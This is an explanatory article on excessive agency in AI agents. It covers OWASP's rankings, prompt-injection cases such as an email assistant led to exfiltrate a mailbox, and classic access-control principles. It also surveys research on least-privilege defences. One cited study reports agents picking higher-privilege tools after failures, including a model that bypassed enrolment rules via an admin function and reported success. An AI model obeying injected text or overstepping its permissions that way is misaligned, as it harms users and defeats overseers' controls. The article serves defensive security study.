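# Excessive agency in AI agents: permission rings, two-person approval and blocking self-approval

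## Excessive agency and the security principles that answer it

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and acts through tools. On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer connects it to external functions, such as one that searches a mailbox or one that deletes a file, and supplies a short description of each. The model can then issue a tool call, a request to run one of those functions with particular inputs. Ordinary software around the model runs the function and returns the result as text, which the model uses to choose its next tool call. The loop continues until the model reports that the task is complete or something outside the model stops it.

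Models misread requests and invent facts, and a tool call based on an invented fact runs like any other. Models also respond to prompt injection, which is text that an attacker inserts to change what a model does. The attacker can type it into the agent's input (direct injection) or leave it in a web page, document or email that the agent will open later (indirect injection).

Prompt injection currently has no complete cure. Jason Soroko of the certificate company Sectigo, in an interview with the security vendor ReversingLabs, attributes this to the architecture of language models, which receive instructions and data together in the context window, the text that the model works from. Databases had a similar weakness, where an attacker could type a command into a form field and the database would run it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterized queries, which send the command and the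 data separately. Language models have no such separation, so Soroko thinks defences can only make a successful injection less likely, not impossible.

### What OWASP means by excessive agency

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes ranked lists of security risks with advice for developers. Its list of ten risks for applications that use large language models (LLMs) includes excessive agency. In the 2025 edition, *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as the weakness that lets a system carry out damaging actions when the model's output is "unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated".

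The definition applies whatever the cause of the bad output. The cause may be a hallucination, a badly written but innocent prompt, or a weak model. It may also be an injection from a malicious user, from a compromised tool that the agent called earlier, or from another agent that an attacker controls. OWASP distinguishes excessive agency, which concerns what the agent has the power to do, from the related risk of improper output handling, which concerns applications that pass a model's text to a browser or database without enough scrutiny.

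OWASP traces excessive agency to one or more of three root causes. One is excessive functionality, which means that the agent can call functions its task does not need. For example, a developer who wants an agent to read documents from a repository might choose a third-party extension (OWASP's 2025 term for a tool) that can also modify and delete them. The agent may also still have access to a plugin that the team tried during development and replaced but never disconnected.

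Excessive permissions arise in the systems a tool connects to. In one of OWASP's examples, an extension that should only read data logs in to a database under an identity that can also insert, update and delete records. In another, an extension that should open one user's files connects through a privileged account with access to every user's files. The distinction from excessive functionality matters because different people usually fix the two problems. The developer decides which functions the model can call, while the database owner decides what each identity is allowed to do in the database.

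Excessive autonomy means that an action with serious consequences goes ahead without an independent check. OWASP's example is an extension that deletes a user's documents without asking the user to confirm. The function may be necessary and the permission correct, since a document manager has to be able to delete documents. But the extension doesn't require anyone other than the model to approve the deletion.

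### Example: an assistant that summarises email

OWASP illustrates all three causes with one example. A person gives a personal assistant access to a mailbox so that it can summarise incoming messages. The task requires reading mail, but the plugin the developer chose also contains a function for sending it.

An attacker sends the person an email containing instructions. When the assistant opens the email to summarize it, those instructions enter the context window along with the person's legitimate request. The model follows the attacker's instructions and issues tool calls to search the inbox for sensitive information, then send the results to the attacker's address. The plugin carries out each call because it has the requested function and its login allows the action.

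Removing any one of the three excesses breaks the sequence, each at a different point:

- With an extension that can only read mail, the model may still ask to send a message, but no function exists to do so.
- With a read-only login, the send function exists and the mail service refuses the request. OWASP suggests OAuth for this, a protocol through which a user grants an application a limited set of rights (a "scope") without handing over a password.
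- With a rule that the user must review every draft and press "send" personally, the attacker's message waits in the drafts folder.

The model is fooled in all three versions. The first two repairs hold however persuasive the attacker's text is, because one removes the function and the other relies on the mail service, which doesn't read the text. The manual review works only if the person checking the draft notices the strange address.

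In the example, removing the send function prevents the leak only if data has no other way out. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary of the newest edition, OWASP now warns about programs that automatically fetch external resources, such as images, when they display a model's output. An assistant with read-only access could then leak data without sending any mail. The injected text would instruct the model to include in its summary an image address containing the private information, and the mail program would request that address from the attacker's server. Removing the send function is still right, but whoever removes it also has to check for other ways data could leak.

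*OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security-testing firm Citadelo, retells the case and adds that if the mail tool runs under a shared service identity instead of the requesting user's, the attacker can send mail as any user in the organisation. The same injection then does far more damage, even though the model is unchanged.

### Measures that prevent and measures that only limit

OWASP lists eight measures that it says can prevent excessive agency:

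- offer the agent only the tools that it needs;
- keep only the necessary functions inside each tool;
- avoid open-ended tools, such as one that runs any shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), when a tool that only writes a file would do;
- give each tool the narrowest permissions on the systems behind it;
- run each tool in the context of the particular user who made the request;
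- require a person to approve high-impact actions;
- let the systems behind the tools decide whether each request is allowed, and never leave that decision to the model;
- clean and check what goes into the model and what comes out of it.

OWASP names two further measures that can reduce the harm but do not prevent the problem. Developers can log and monitor what the tools do, to notice and respond to undesirable actions. They can also limit the rate of actions, so that fewer undesirable ones happen before anyone notices. In the mailbox case, a rate limit on sending would slow the attacker down.

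Rate limits work best against damage that builds up over many actions. An agent that would leak a thousand customer records one message at a time leaks far fewer under a limit of ten messages an hour. But an agent can delete a production database with one call, which even a limit of one call an hour permits. Logging is also weak against irreversible actions, because an accurate record of the deletion doesn't restore the database.

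Most of the eight "prevent" measures stop a harmful tool call from taking effect, but none reliably stops the model from issuing one. Cleaning inputs and outputs fits the "prevent" label least well, because it works by recognising bad text, and an attacker can rephrase. Human approval has a similar weakness because people sometimes approve the wrong thing. Pete Pickerill, co-founder of the database software company Liquibase, told ReversingLabs that every mitigation on the newest list limits damage after an injection succeeds. This is compatible with OWASP's division, because an injection can succeed in making the model issue a harmful call that is then blocked.

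### From eighth place to third

Excessive agency entered OWASP's list in 2023 in eighth place, as LLM08. It rose to sixth in the 2025 edition, as the software company Timeplus notes in a slide deck on that edition. In early August 2026, OWASP released a new edition that ranks it third, as LLM03, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information. Excessive agency rose three places in that edition, while unbounded consumption, the risk of runaway computing costs, rose four, so Invicti is mistaken in calling excessive agency's climb the biggest on the list.

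The text of the entry changed much less than its rank. Citadelo finds that OWASP's mitigations are close to those of 2025 and the three root causes are the same, even though the whole document grew from 46 pages to 122. NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column by a Japanese IT services company, also reports no particular additions to the entry and concludes that dangers already foreseen have now surfaced in real use. The term "extensions" has given way to "tools", as the paraphrase in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* shows.

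OWASP's entry on excessive agency now refers readers to a separate list, the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first published in December 2025. That list treats models as actors with tools, memory that lasts between sessions and downstream effects, while the LLM list treats the model as a component inside an application.

The other difference is a diagram. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), an article on a Taiwanese technology site, describes it as concentric circles, with ways into a system on the outside, amplifiers in the middle and the final harm at the centre. Excessive agency is one of the amplifiers. An injection by itself makes a model produce the wrong text, and excessive agency turns that text into leaked data or an executed command. A dashed outline shows that excessive agency belongs to more than one ring, since an attack can also begin with a compromised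 tool.

The Japanese column quotes an example of this amplification from the 2026 entry on prompt injection. An attacker plants text in a channel that people trust but that requires little privilege, such as an issue tracker or a support ticket. A user's model reads the text and acts with the user's stronger credentials, copying out code repositories or database contents. The attacker could not have done this directly.

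### How OWASP ranked the risks, and what the ranking can show

Earlier editions of the list relied only on practitioners' votes. For 2026, Steve Wilson, who founded the list, and his colleagues also gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. They built classifiers to assign each record to a category, and 6,639 records (86%) had enough detail to classify, Wilson told ReversingLabs. The ranking weighted the vote at 75% and the incidents at 25%.

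Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) quotes the project leaders' reason for giving votes 75% of the weight and incidents 25%, which is that a single noisy year of data should not overturn the judgment of people who do the work. Incidents can still change a risk's rank when they differ sharply from the votes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each risk gets one score from 0 to 1 for votes and another for incidents. A risk that scores 1.0 on votes and 0.2 on incidents ends at 0.75 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.80, and stays ahead of a risk that scores 0.7 on both. A risk that scores 0.2 on votes and 0.9 on incidents ends at 0.375, and overtakes a risk that scores 0.3 on both.

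Prompt injection kept first place, where voters had ranked it, although it would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation rose from ninth to seventh, since voters ranked it near the bottom but it ranked near the top by incidents.

Michael Bargury, co-founder of the agent security company Zenity, says in the September announcement from OWASP (2026) that expert judgment and the record agree most clearly on excessive agency. His company sells protection against this risk, but Invicti and Help Net Security also report the agreement. This is decent evidence that practitioners' worry about agents is based on real events. Jeremy London of Keeper Security, another of ReversingLabs' interviewees, offers a plausible explanation: most early LLM applications were chat windows or single-step tools, but by 2026 agents with memory, file access and multistep tasks had become the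 norm.

The ranking does not show how likely a particular agent is to cause harm. Estimating that would require knowing how many agents ran without incident, but an incident database contains only publicly reported failures. A rise in rank may mean that each agent has become more dangerous, or only that there are many more agents. Ranks are also relative. Advait Patel, a security engineer, told ReversingLabs that improper output handling fell from fifth place to tenth because other risks became more urgent, not because it became safe.

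Low counts are even harder to interpret. OWASP attributes the scarcity of prompt injection incidents to a "defense effect", in which teams work so hard to prevent injection that few successful attacks reach a public database. That may well be true, but the count alone cannot confirm it, because there would also be few incidents if people overestimated the risk. The ranks also depend partly on which label a classifier gives an incident, since categories overlap. The mailbox attack, for example, is a prompt injection, a case of excessive agency and a disclosure of sensitive information.

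The main limitation of the incident record is that it counts where damage occurred but does not compare agents that had narrow permissions with similar agents that had broad ones. It is therefore stronger evidence that excessive agency is a problem than that any particular remedy works.

### Containment, and an objection to it

In the 2026 edition, OWASP assumes that models will fail. It advises developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when a model is fooled. Wilson told ReversingLabs that three years earlier the project had thought that sufficient care could largely avoid prompt injection, and that this had proved false. OWASP has since taken on the Agent Control Standard, a specification for enforcing rules on agents while they run.

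Larry Maccherone, founder of the software firm Lumenize, thinks excessive agency is ranked too high and disagrees with much of what the industry will do about it. He argues that a system can repair its own security gaps only if the AI has enough agency, so restrictions make the system less capable and less secure. He also argues that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance, because the agent generates it afresh on every run, whereas conventional software is fixed and a reviewer can read it and sign it off. He would rather invest in feedback that detects failures quickly, finds their cause and lets the system adapt.

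The second argument is right about reviewing an agent before release, and it is a good reason not to certify an agent once and then leave it alone. It has less force against permissions. A database can refuse deletions from a certain identity without predicting what the agent will do, because it checks each request as it arrives. Dave Hayes of the identity company FusionAuth also says in ReversingLabs' article that permissions can be deterministic even when the model is probabilistic. Feedback helps only after a failure, which is good enough for a broken test suite but too late for a leaked mailbox. The argument about self-repair does identify a real drawback, and an agent with a legitimate repair job needs the permissions for that job.

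### Least privilege, complete mediation and separation of privilege

Most of OWASP's remedies are older than language models. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, computer scientists at MIT, set out eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Many people had begun to share one large computer and needed protection from each other's mistakes and curiosity. Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles more as warnings than as absolute rules, meaning that a design that violates one should be reviewed again.

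Least privilege is the principle that every program and user should hold only the privileges the job needs. Saltzer and Schroeder justify it first as a way to limit the damage from accidents and errors, so it suits agents, which do harm by misunderstanding as well as under attack. They add that when something goes wrong, investigators have fewer programs to examine, because fewer could have caused it. OWASP's advice on tools, functions and permissions applies this principle to each.

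Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder conclude that the system must reliably identify the source of each request, and that designers should be suspicious of schemes that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. OWASP cites the principle when it tells developers to have the systems behind the tools validate every request. An agent with a restricted file-deletion tool and an unrestricted shell violates the principle, because it can delete files through the shell without passing the tool's check.

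Under fail-safe defaults, a third principle in the 1975 paper, a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder favor this default because a legitimate user will complain about a missing permission and somebody will fix it, while nobody may notice for years that a designer forgot to forbid something. Engineers now say that a check "fails closed" when it refuses every request on which it errors, times out or lacks information.

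Separation of privilege means that a mechanism that needs two keys is stronger than one that needs only one. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the observation to the computer scientist Roger Needham and give the examples of a bank's safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that fires only when two people both give the correct command. The mechanism is stronger because different people, organisations or programs hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to unlock it. Requiring two people to approve an agent's action derives directly from this principle.

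### The rings of Multics

Saltzer and Schroeder had worked on Multics, an operating system that MIT, Bell Laboratories and General Electric began developing in the 1960s. Multics arranged privilege in rings. *A Hardware Architecture for Implementing Protection Rings* (Schroeder and Saltzer, 1972) describes hardware for eight rings, numbered 0 to 7. Ring 0 held the most sensitive parts of the operating system. Each ring included all the access of the rings with higher numbers, so a lower number meant more privilege.

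Multics kept programs and data in units called segments, and each segment carried numbers that set which rings could do what with it. If a data segment had a write limit of 1 and a read limit of 4, a program in ring 1 could read and change it, a program in ring 4 could only read it, and a program in ring 5 could do neither. The processor checked these limits on every memory reference, which is complete mediation in hardware.

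Programs in outer rings still needed services from inner rings, and they requested them through gates, which were fixed entry points that the inner program's designer had created for this purpose. A program in ring 4 could enter ring 0 only through a gate, so the code behind the gate could always examine the request.

Gates leave one opening, because the outer program can pass the inner one the address of something that the outer program has no right to touch, and the inner program may then read or overwrite it on the outer program's behalf. Multics closed this opening by having the processor track the least privileged ring that could have influenced an address and check the access against that ring's permissions. Security engineers now call a program a confused deputy if a caller with less authority can trick it into misusing its own. An agent that reads an attacker's support ticket and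 acts on it with a user's credentials is a confused deputy. OWASP's rule that tools should run in the context of the requesting user is only a partial answer, because it stops users from exploiting the tool's authority but does not stop the ticket's author from exploiting the user's.

Rings rank privilege in a single order, from most to least. If a payroll program and a mail program both run in ring 4, rings alone cannot give them different permissions or keep them out of each other's data. Multics therefore also gave each segment a list of the users who could access it. Permission rings for agents have the same limit because they also rank agents or actions by privilege.

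### Separation of duties

Rings and permissions determine whether a party may act, but they offer little protection when an authorized party acts wrongly. David Clark and David Wilson addressed this problem in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They argued that military security is mainly about keeping secrets, while businesses worry more about fraud and error and so need to protect data from improper change.

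Their model has two main parts. The first is the well-formed transaction, which means that users can change important data only through procedures that somebody has certified to leave the data consistent. The standard example is double-entry bookkeeping, where every entry in one account has a matching entry in another. The system keeps a list of which user may run which procedure on which data. A procedure that accepts outside input must either turn it into valid data or reject it.

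The second part is separation of duties, which divides a sensitive task so that no single party can complete it alone. Clark and Wilson give the example of purchasing goods, where one person authorises the order, another records the arrival of the goods, a third records the invoice and a fourth authorises payment. A clerk who invents an order cannot get money out of the company, because somebody else would have to record the arrival of goods that never came. Clark and Wilson also require that whoever certifies a procedure must not have the right to run it.

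Separation of duties resembles the two-key mechanism, but where a two-key lock accepts any two valid keys for a single action, separation of duties governs who may hold which role across a whole task. It can therefore exclude a particular person from a particular step. The ban on self-approval for agents comes from this principle. Whoever initiates an action, whether an agent or the person who instructed it, cannot also approve it.

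In the Clark-Wilson model, an agent takes the place of the user. A language model can't be certified as a procedure because it doesn't behave the same way each time, but the tools it calls can be. The agent is then treated like any other fallible user and may run only some of them. A purchasing agent that can create an order, mark it as received and release the payment combines three of the roles in Clark and Wilson's example, and a single invoice containing injected instructions could cause it to perform all three.

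Clark and Wilson acknowledged that separation of duty fails if the parties collude, and they suggested choosing people for a step at random so that conspirators cannot count on being paired. With agents, separation can fail even without collusion. Two agents that run the same model and read the same poisoned document may make the same mistake, in which case the second approval adds very little.

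## Limiting an agent's tools and credentials to its task

A team that adopts least privilege still has to decide where to make the cuts. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, distinguish five levels at which privilege can be too broad:

- the tools that the agent can see;
- whether the current step may call a particular tool;
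- the arguments (inputs) that the call may contain;
- how much data the tool returns to the model;
- how much authority passes to a sub-agent, meaning a second agent that takes over part of the task.

### The five levels in a refund agent

Suppose Mara, a support clerk at an online shop, asks an agent to refund order 1182, a $40 kettle that arrived broken. The shop's systems have functions for reading orders and support tickets, issuing refunds, changing customers' bank details and exporting the customer list.

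The agent needs access to only three of these tools: read an order, read a ticket and issue a refund. An attacker's message in the ticket then cannot make it export the customer list, because it has no tool for that.

The agent does not need the refund tool at every step, so software outside the model can keep the tool locked until the order system confirms that the kettle arrived and that nobody has refunded it yet. This also prevents a second payment if the agent mistakenly repeats the step.

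Once the refund tool is unlocked, the agent could still send $4,000 to a stranger. A limit on the tool's arguments prevents this by accepting only order 1182, an amount up to $40, and the card that paid for the kettle. An attacker who controls the text of the ticket can then trigger only the refund that Mara already requested.

The order record may also contain the customer's address and purchase history. Anything that enters the model's context can leak through a later tool call or the final answer, so the tool should return only the item, price, delivery date and last four digits of the card.

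Finally, the agent might ask a sub-agent to check the customer's photo of the kettle. The sub-agent needs to read one attachment, not use the refund tool. The authority a sub-agent inherits needs its own rule because the agent that delegates the work usually also proposes how much authority to pass on. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents in which the software sets a limit on authority for the whole task before the agent reads any files or tool output. Sub-agents can receive only authority within that limit, and text that an agent reads later cannot raise it.

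Common tools for building agents cover only part of this. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audits specific versions of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks each call and its arguments before running it. With those defaults, cutting the refund agent's tool list would still have left the $4,000 refund possible.

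OAuth has a similar gap. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) notes that an OAuth scope covers a kind of operation, such as starting a transfer, but does not specify the amount or recipient. The paper proposes PAuth, which derives exact permissions from the wording of the user's task. In tests, PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every adversarial call, both in a deployment of the agent OpenClaw and on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel and office tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data. Surapani and colleagues caution that a manipulated prompt may request more than the user intended, and that task wording can be ambiguous. For example, "sort out this customer's complaint" is harder to translate into permissions than "refund order 1182".

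### Whose credentials the tool should use

A tool also needs an identity to log in to the system behind it. One shared account with enough permissions for every request the agent might receive is easy to set up, but it can turn the tool into a confused deputy, a program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who has less.

Suppose the refund tool logs in with a finance account that can refund any order up to $10,000, while Mara's own login covers only orders assigned to her, up to $100. A customer writes in a ticket that the agent must also refund order 2077 for $900. If the agent obeys and no argument limit stops it, the payment service receives a valid request from the finance account and pays. The service cannot detect that the request began with a customer. Mara could also exploit the finance account by asking the agent for refunds she isn't allowed to issue. In either case,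 the payment log would record the finance account, not the person behind the request.

If the tool uses Mara's credentials, the payment service refuses the $900 refund regardless of the ticket's text. This follows OWASP's rule to run tools in the requesting user's context, which Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* also recommends to app makers.

Authority can also widen partway through a task. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a request for payment, which the agent passes to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the user had authorised only reading. The sub-agent then pays with a valid credential. Agents are especially prone to this because the attacker's request arrives inside a document, and because the authority passes through several people and programs before it is used.

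The user's own credentials may still be far too broad. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where programmers store code in repositories. With a common type of access token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can reach. It needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. In a reported attack, text in a public repository led an agent to copy out its user's private code. A token that could read only that public repository would have prevented this. The credential should therefore belong to the requesting user but allow only part of what that user may do.

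### How often agents choose more privilege than they need

Some excess privilege comes with the components that developers install, such as skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend an agent. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 published skills and confirmed that 6,590 of them, almost 10%, were over-privileged. Constraining them made excessive actions run 88.56% less often, and legitimate tasks still finished.

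An agent can also choose a tool with more privilege than its task requires. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (June 2026), Yang, Bu and colleagues built 544 simulated scenarios to test whether agents do this. Each scenario gave the agent a task and six tools, three with lower privilege and three with higher. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that every tool could complete the task alone, so an agent never needed a higher-privilege one.

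The agent had up to five turns. Each weaker tool failed on its first use with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and worked on the second. The stronger tools worked immediately. Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a stronger tool before trying every weaker one.

Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate at 64.9%, followed by LLaMA-3.1-8B at 55.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

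Tool failures had a large effect on whether agents chose stronger tools. GPT-5.2 chose one at the outset in only 5 scenarios, but did so in 13 after trying one weaker tool and in 35 after trying two. In one case, a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, had to enrol a student in a biology course. The normal enrolment tool returned a message to retry because the service was briefly unavailable. The model instead used an administrator's function that bypassed every enrolment rule, then reported success.

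The study is better evidence of what triggers overreach than of how often it happens. Its percentages don't estimate the rate among deployed agents, because every weaker tool failed once, which is far more failure than most systems produce, and the models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier. A team that tests a GPT-5.2 agent only while every tool is working would miss most of its overreach.

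Ordinary safety training did not reliably reduce over-privileged choices. Yang and colleagues trained two small models with AgentAlign, which teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. Scores for harmful behaviour fell steeply in both, but over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. A plausible explanation is that a task like enrolling a student is harmless, so the agent has no reason to refuse it.

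They also compared written instructions with training aimed at the problem. The instructions told the agent to prefer minimal privilege, avoid elevated permissions and retry at the same level before moving up. These lowered the rate, but less so once tools began to fail. Training worked better. It started with examples of careful tool choice, followed by reinforcement learning that rewarded finishing with weaker tools and penalised early use of stronger ones. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.02%, while its scores on general tests stayed within about 1% of where they had been.

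Part of that gain may be specific to the benchmark. The weaker tools in the training scenarios also failed once and then worked, so a model could learn that a second try always succeeds. Even if the whole gain carries over to real work, an agent that overreaches in more than a quarter of such cases still needs limits that do not depend on its choices.

### Withholding risky tools until a step needs them

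Fixed limits suit an agent that does one job. For agents with varied jobs, several recent systems adjust permissions as the task proceeds.

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) proposes risk-aware causal gating, which limits the tools an agent can see at each step. Someone first records, in a fixed format, the facts each tool requires, the facts it produces and its risk level. A risky tool's record also lists an authorisation fact, such as "refund approved". At each step, software searches for a route from the facts established so far to the goal and shows the agent only the next tool on that route. If that tool is risky and its authorisation fact is missing, the software withholds it and offers a step that could establish the fact, such as a confirmation screen. If no trusted step can do so, the agent has to stop and ask for help.

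The software chooses the route with the lowest score:

score = number of steps + λ × total risk

Low, medium and high risk count as 0, 1 and 4, and the operator sets a higher λ to avoid risk more strongly. Suppose the refund agent can correct an order either by deleting it in one high-risk step or by taking four low-risk steps. With λ = 0.5, the deletion scores 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 and the safe route scores 4, so the software picks the deletion for its lower score. It then withholds the deletion tool because its use isn't authorised, and the agent may get stuck. With λ = 2, the deletion scores 9, so the software picks the safe route. The choice changes at λ = (4 − 1) / 4 = 0.75, the difference in steps divided by the deletion's risk.

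Iyer and Babu tested the method on 182 synthetic tasks and 240 attacks. Their test agent was a simple program that obeyed an attacker's instruction whenever the necessary tool was visible.

| What the agent could see | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 tools | 100% | 100% |
| Ten best keyword matches | 100% | 100% |
| Every tool whose required facts were present | 75% | 100% |
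| Next tool on the shortest route | 25% | 100% |
| Causal gating, λ = 0.5 | 0% | 89% |
| Causal gating, λ = 2 | 0% | 100% |

Seven commercially hosted models then replaced the test program. Under attack, the rate of high-risk calls was 25% for every model with shortest-route filtering and 0% with causal gating. Causal gating used about 17% more tokens, the units of text that providers charge for.

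The zero follows from the design, since an agent cannot call a tool that the software has withheld. It holds only if outside text cannot create an authorisation fact. If a sentence in a ticket could set "refund approved", the defence would fail, as Iyer and Babu confirm. Causal gating also does not check the arguments of an authorised tool, so the refund agent would still need its $40 limit. The researchers wrote the tool descriptions used in the tests carefully, so the tests don't show how the method performs with the incomplete descriptions that many real tools have.

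### Rules that tighten automatically and loosen only with approval

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts the arguments an agent can pass to a tool as well as the tools it can call. It checks every tool call against a list of rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. An SMT solver, a program that decides questions of formal logic, then checks whether each change would allow any call that the old rules blocked. Changes that would do so need approval, and the rest take effect automatically.

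In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the rules allow the agent only to search for that email. To complete the list, the agent must summarize recent mail and post the summary to the user's account on the chat service Slack. Reading mail and posting messages are new permissions, so they need approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the rules automatically narrow to allow messages only to that recipient. A later email contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. Sending mail would require another new permission, which the approver could refuse.

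Progent cut the rate of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on Agent Security Bench. Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before, with a marginal loss for some models. A simpler defence that removed whole tools and ignored their arguments blocked more legitimate work and let more attacks through. This is good evidence for restricting the arguments an agent can pass to a tool, not just which tools it can use.

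In the main tests, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user, so the solver's check blocked nothing. The attack rates were low largely because injections seldom led the rule-writing model to add a harmful permission. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) identifies this reliance on the model as a weakness, because hostile text in a tool's output could cause it to relax the rules. When a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion, the attack rate fell to 0%, but the experiment assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness. Only 6% of the rule changes were expansions, so such a reviewer would not have to respond constantly.

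*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses permissions that online services already define. It arranges them in a hierarchy, in which a broad permission includes narrower ones, and looks for the smallest set that covers the task. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope settles the remaining choices by minimising a numerical score, without discussing whether the answer is unique. There may be more than one answer. Suppose the refund agent could confirm a delivery by reading either all of one customer's orders or all of one day's shipments. Neither permission includes the other, so which is "least" depends on the scores somebody has assigned.

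### Putting a price on authority

Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, in which an agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow more for a limited time, within bounds its owner has set. Each borrowed permission draws down a budget for as long as the agent holds it, and the agent can see how much of the budget an extra permission would use. When the budget reaches zero, the software that issues credentials withdraws every borrowed permission.

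Each minute of access uses up the budget at a rate that depends on the permissions granted and the session's context. Read access has a weight of 1, write access 3 and administrative access 9. The system multiplies the total by a factor that depends on how many of three properties the session has: exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data, and the ability to send or change things externally. The factor is 1.5 for one property and 3 for two. The system refuses any request that would combine all three, regardless of the budget.

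In the worked example, a coding agent has read public issues, which are untrusted text, and has to repair a public program. Reading the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Write access adds a second property, so reading and writing together use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute, and a small addition for repeated requests raises this to 14. An agent that reads for six minutes, then reads and writes for six more, uses 93 units. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240.

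In the same example, an attacker injects an instruction telling the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent gets temporary access to eight private repositories before the budget stops it. It can't publish anything, because the session already combines untrusted text with sensitive data. Publishing stays blocked after the access expires, because the model's context may still contain the code.

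These figures come from an illustrative simulation, and Parkinson and colleagues present the scheme as a research proposal. Nobody has yet measured how many attacks it would stop or how much legitimate work it would block. It is also unclear whether agents would respond to prices, since Yang and colleagues found that advice about privilege became less effective when tools failed. The budget and the ban on combining all three properties would still work if the agent ignored every price.

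### Harmless permissions that combine

Reviewing agents one at a time can miss dangers that arise between them. Suppose the shop splits its refund work to keep customers' text away from the agent that issues refunds. One agent reads incoming email and writes summaries into order records. A second agent reads those records and issues refunds. Each may look safe on its own, because the first cannot issue refunds and the second never opens an email. But an attacker can write an email that the first agent copies into a summary, and the second agent may read that summary as an instruction to pay.

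*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) describes a way to search for such paths. The method first draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second can read, or if the two can exchange messages. It then keeps only the arrows that connect distant or sensitive parts of the organisation. The distance between two resources is 2^−(2D+1) multiplied by a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2, where D is the level in the organisation chart at which their branches meet.

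In Parisel's example, a finance agent can write wire transfers and an engineering agent can read the list of files in a software release. They share only an approval queue. Finance and engineering meet one level below the top of the chart, so the distance is 2^−3 × 1.75 = 0.21875. That equals the example's threshold, so the arrow stays. The method then flags a problem, because the finance agent's approvals can unlock access for the engineering agent. A policy owner would have to authorise each remaining arrow, redesign the workflow or remove a permission.

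Parisel gives a worked example but no measurements. The method is deliberately cautious, and an arrow between two agents does not prove that anything harmful has passed between them. In a large company, the method could produce many false alarms, and someone would first have to label every resource.

Permissions can also combine within a single agent. Surapani and colleagues describe an assistant that is allowed to read a person's calendar, location, email and contacts. From these it could infer a relationship that none of the four reveals alone. They consider limiting such combinations one of the main unsolved problems in authorising agents. The three-property rule in elastic least privilege partly addresses this problem because sub-agents inherit the session's properties, but it cannot track data that passes to an unrelated agent.

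### The objection that nobody knows the next step in advance

People use agents largely because they don't want to specify every step. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, explain why this makes least privilege hard to apply. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. An agent has only a request in ordinary language, and the next request may be quite different.

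They give the example of a user who asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent needs to open that issue and write in the comment box, and should have access to nothing else. The user then asks for a summary of the issue. The system could erase the agent's context and work out new permissions from the new request, which is secure but discards what the agent had learned. Or it could keep the context and adjust the permissions while the context may contain an attacker's text.

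Progent's results are the best available evidence, and they suggest that software can predict an agent's needs well enough to be useful, at least on benchmark tasks, which are short and well defined. Rules that a model wrote from the request alone, and that stayed fixed for the whole task, reduced successful attacks, because many requests state a clear goal. Letting the rules change during the task improved both security and task completion, even when every expansion of the agent's permissions was approved. A coding agent that works for a day on a vague request would probably need more expansions, and each one gives an attacker another opportunity.

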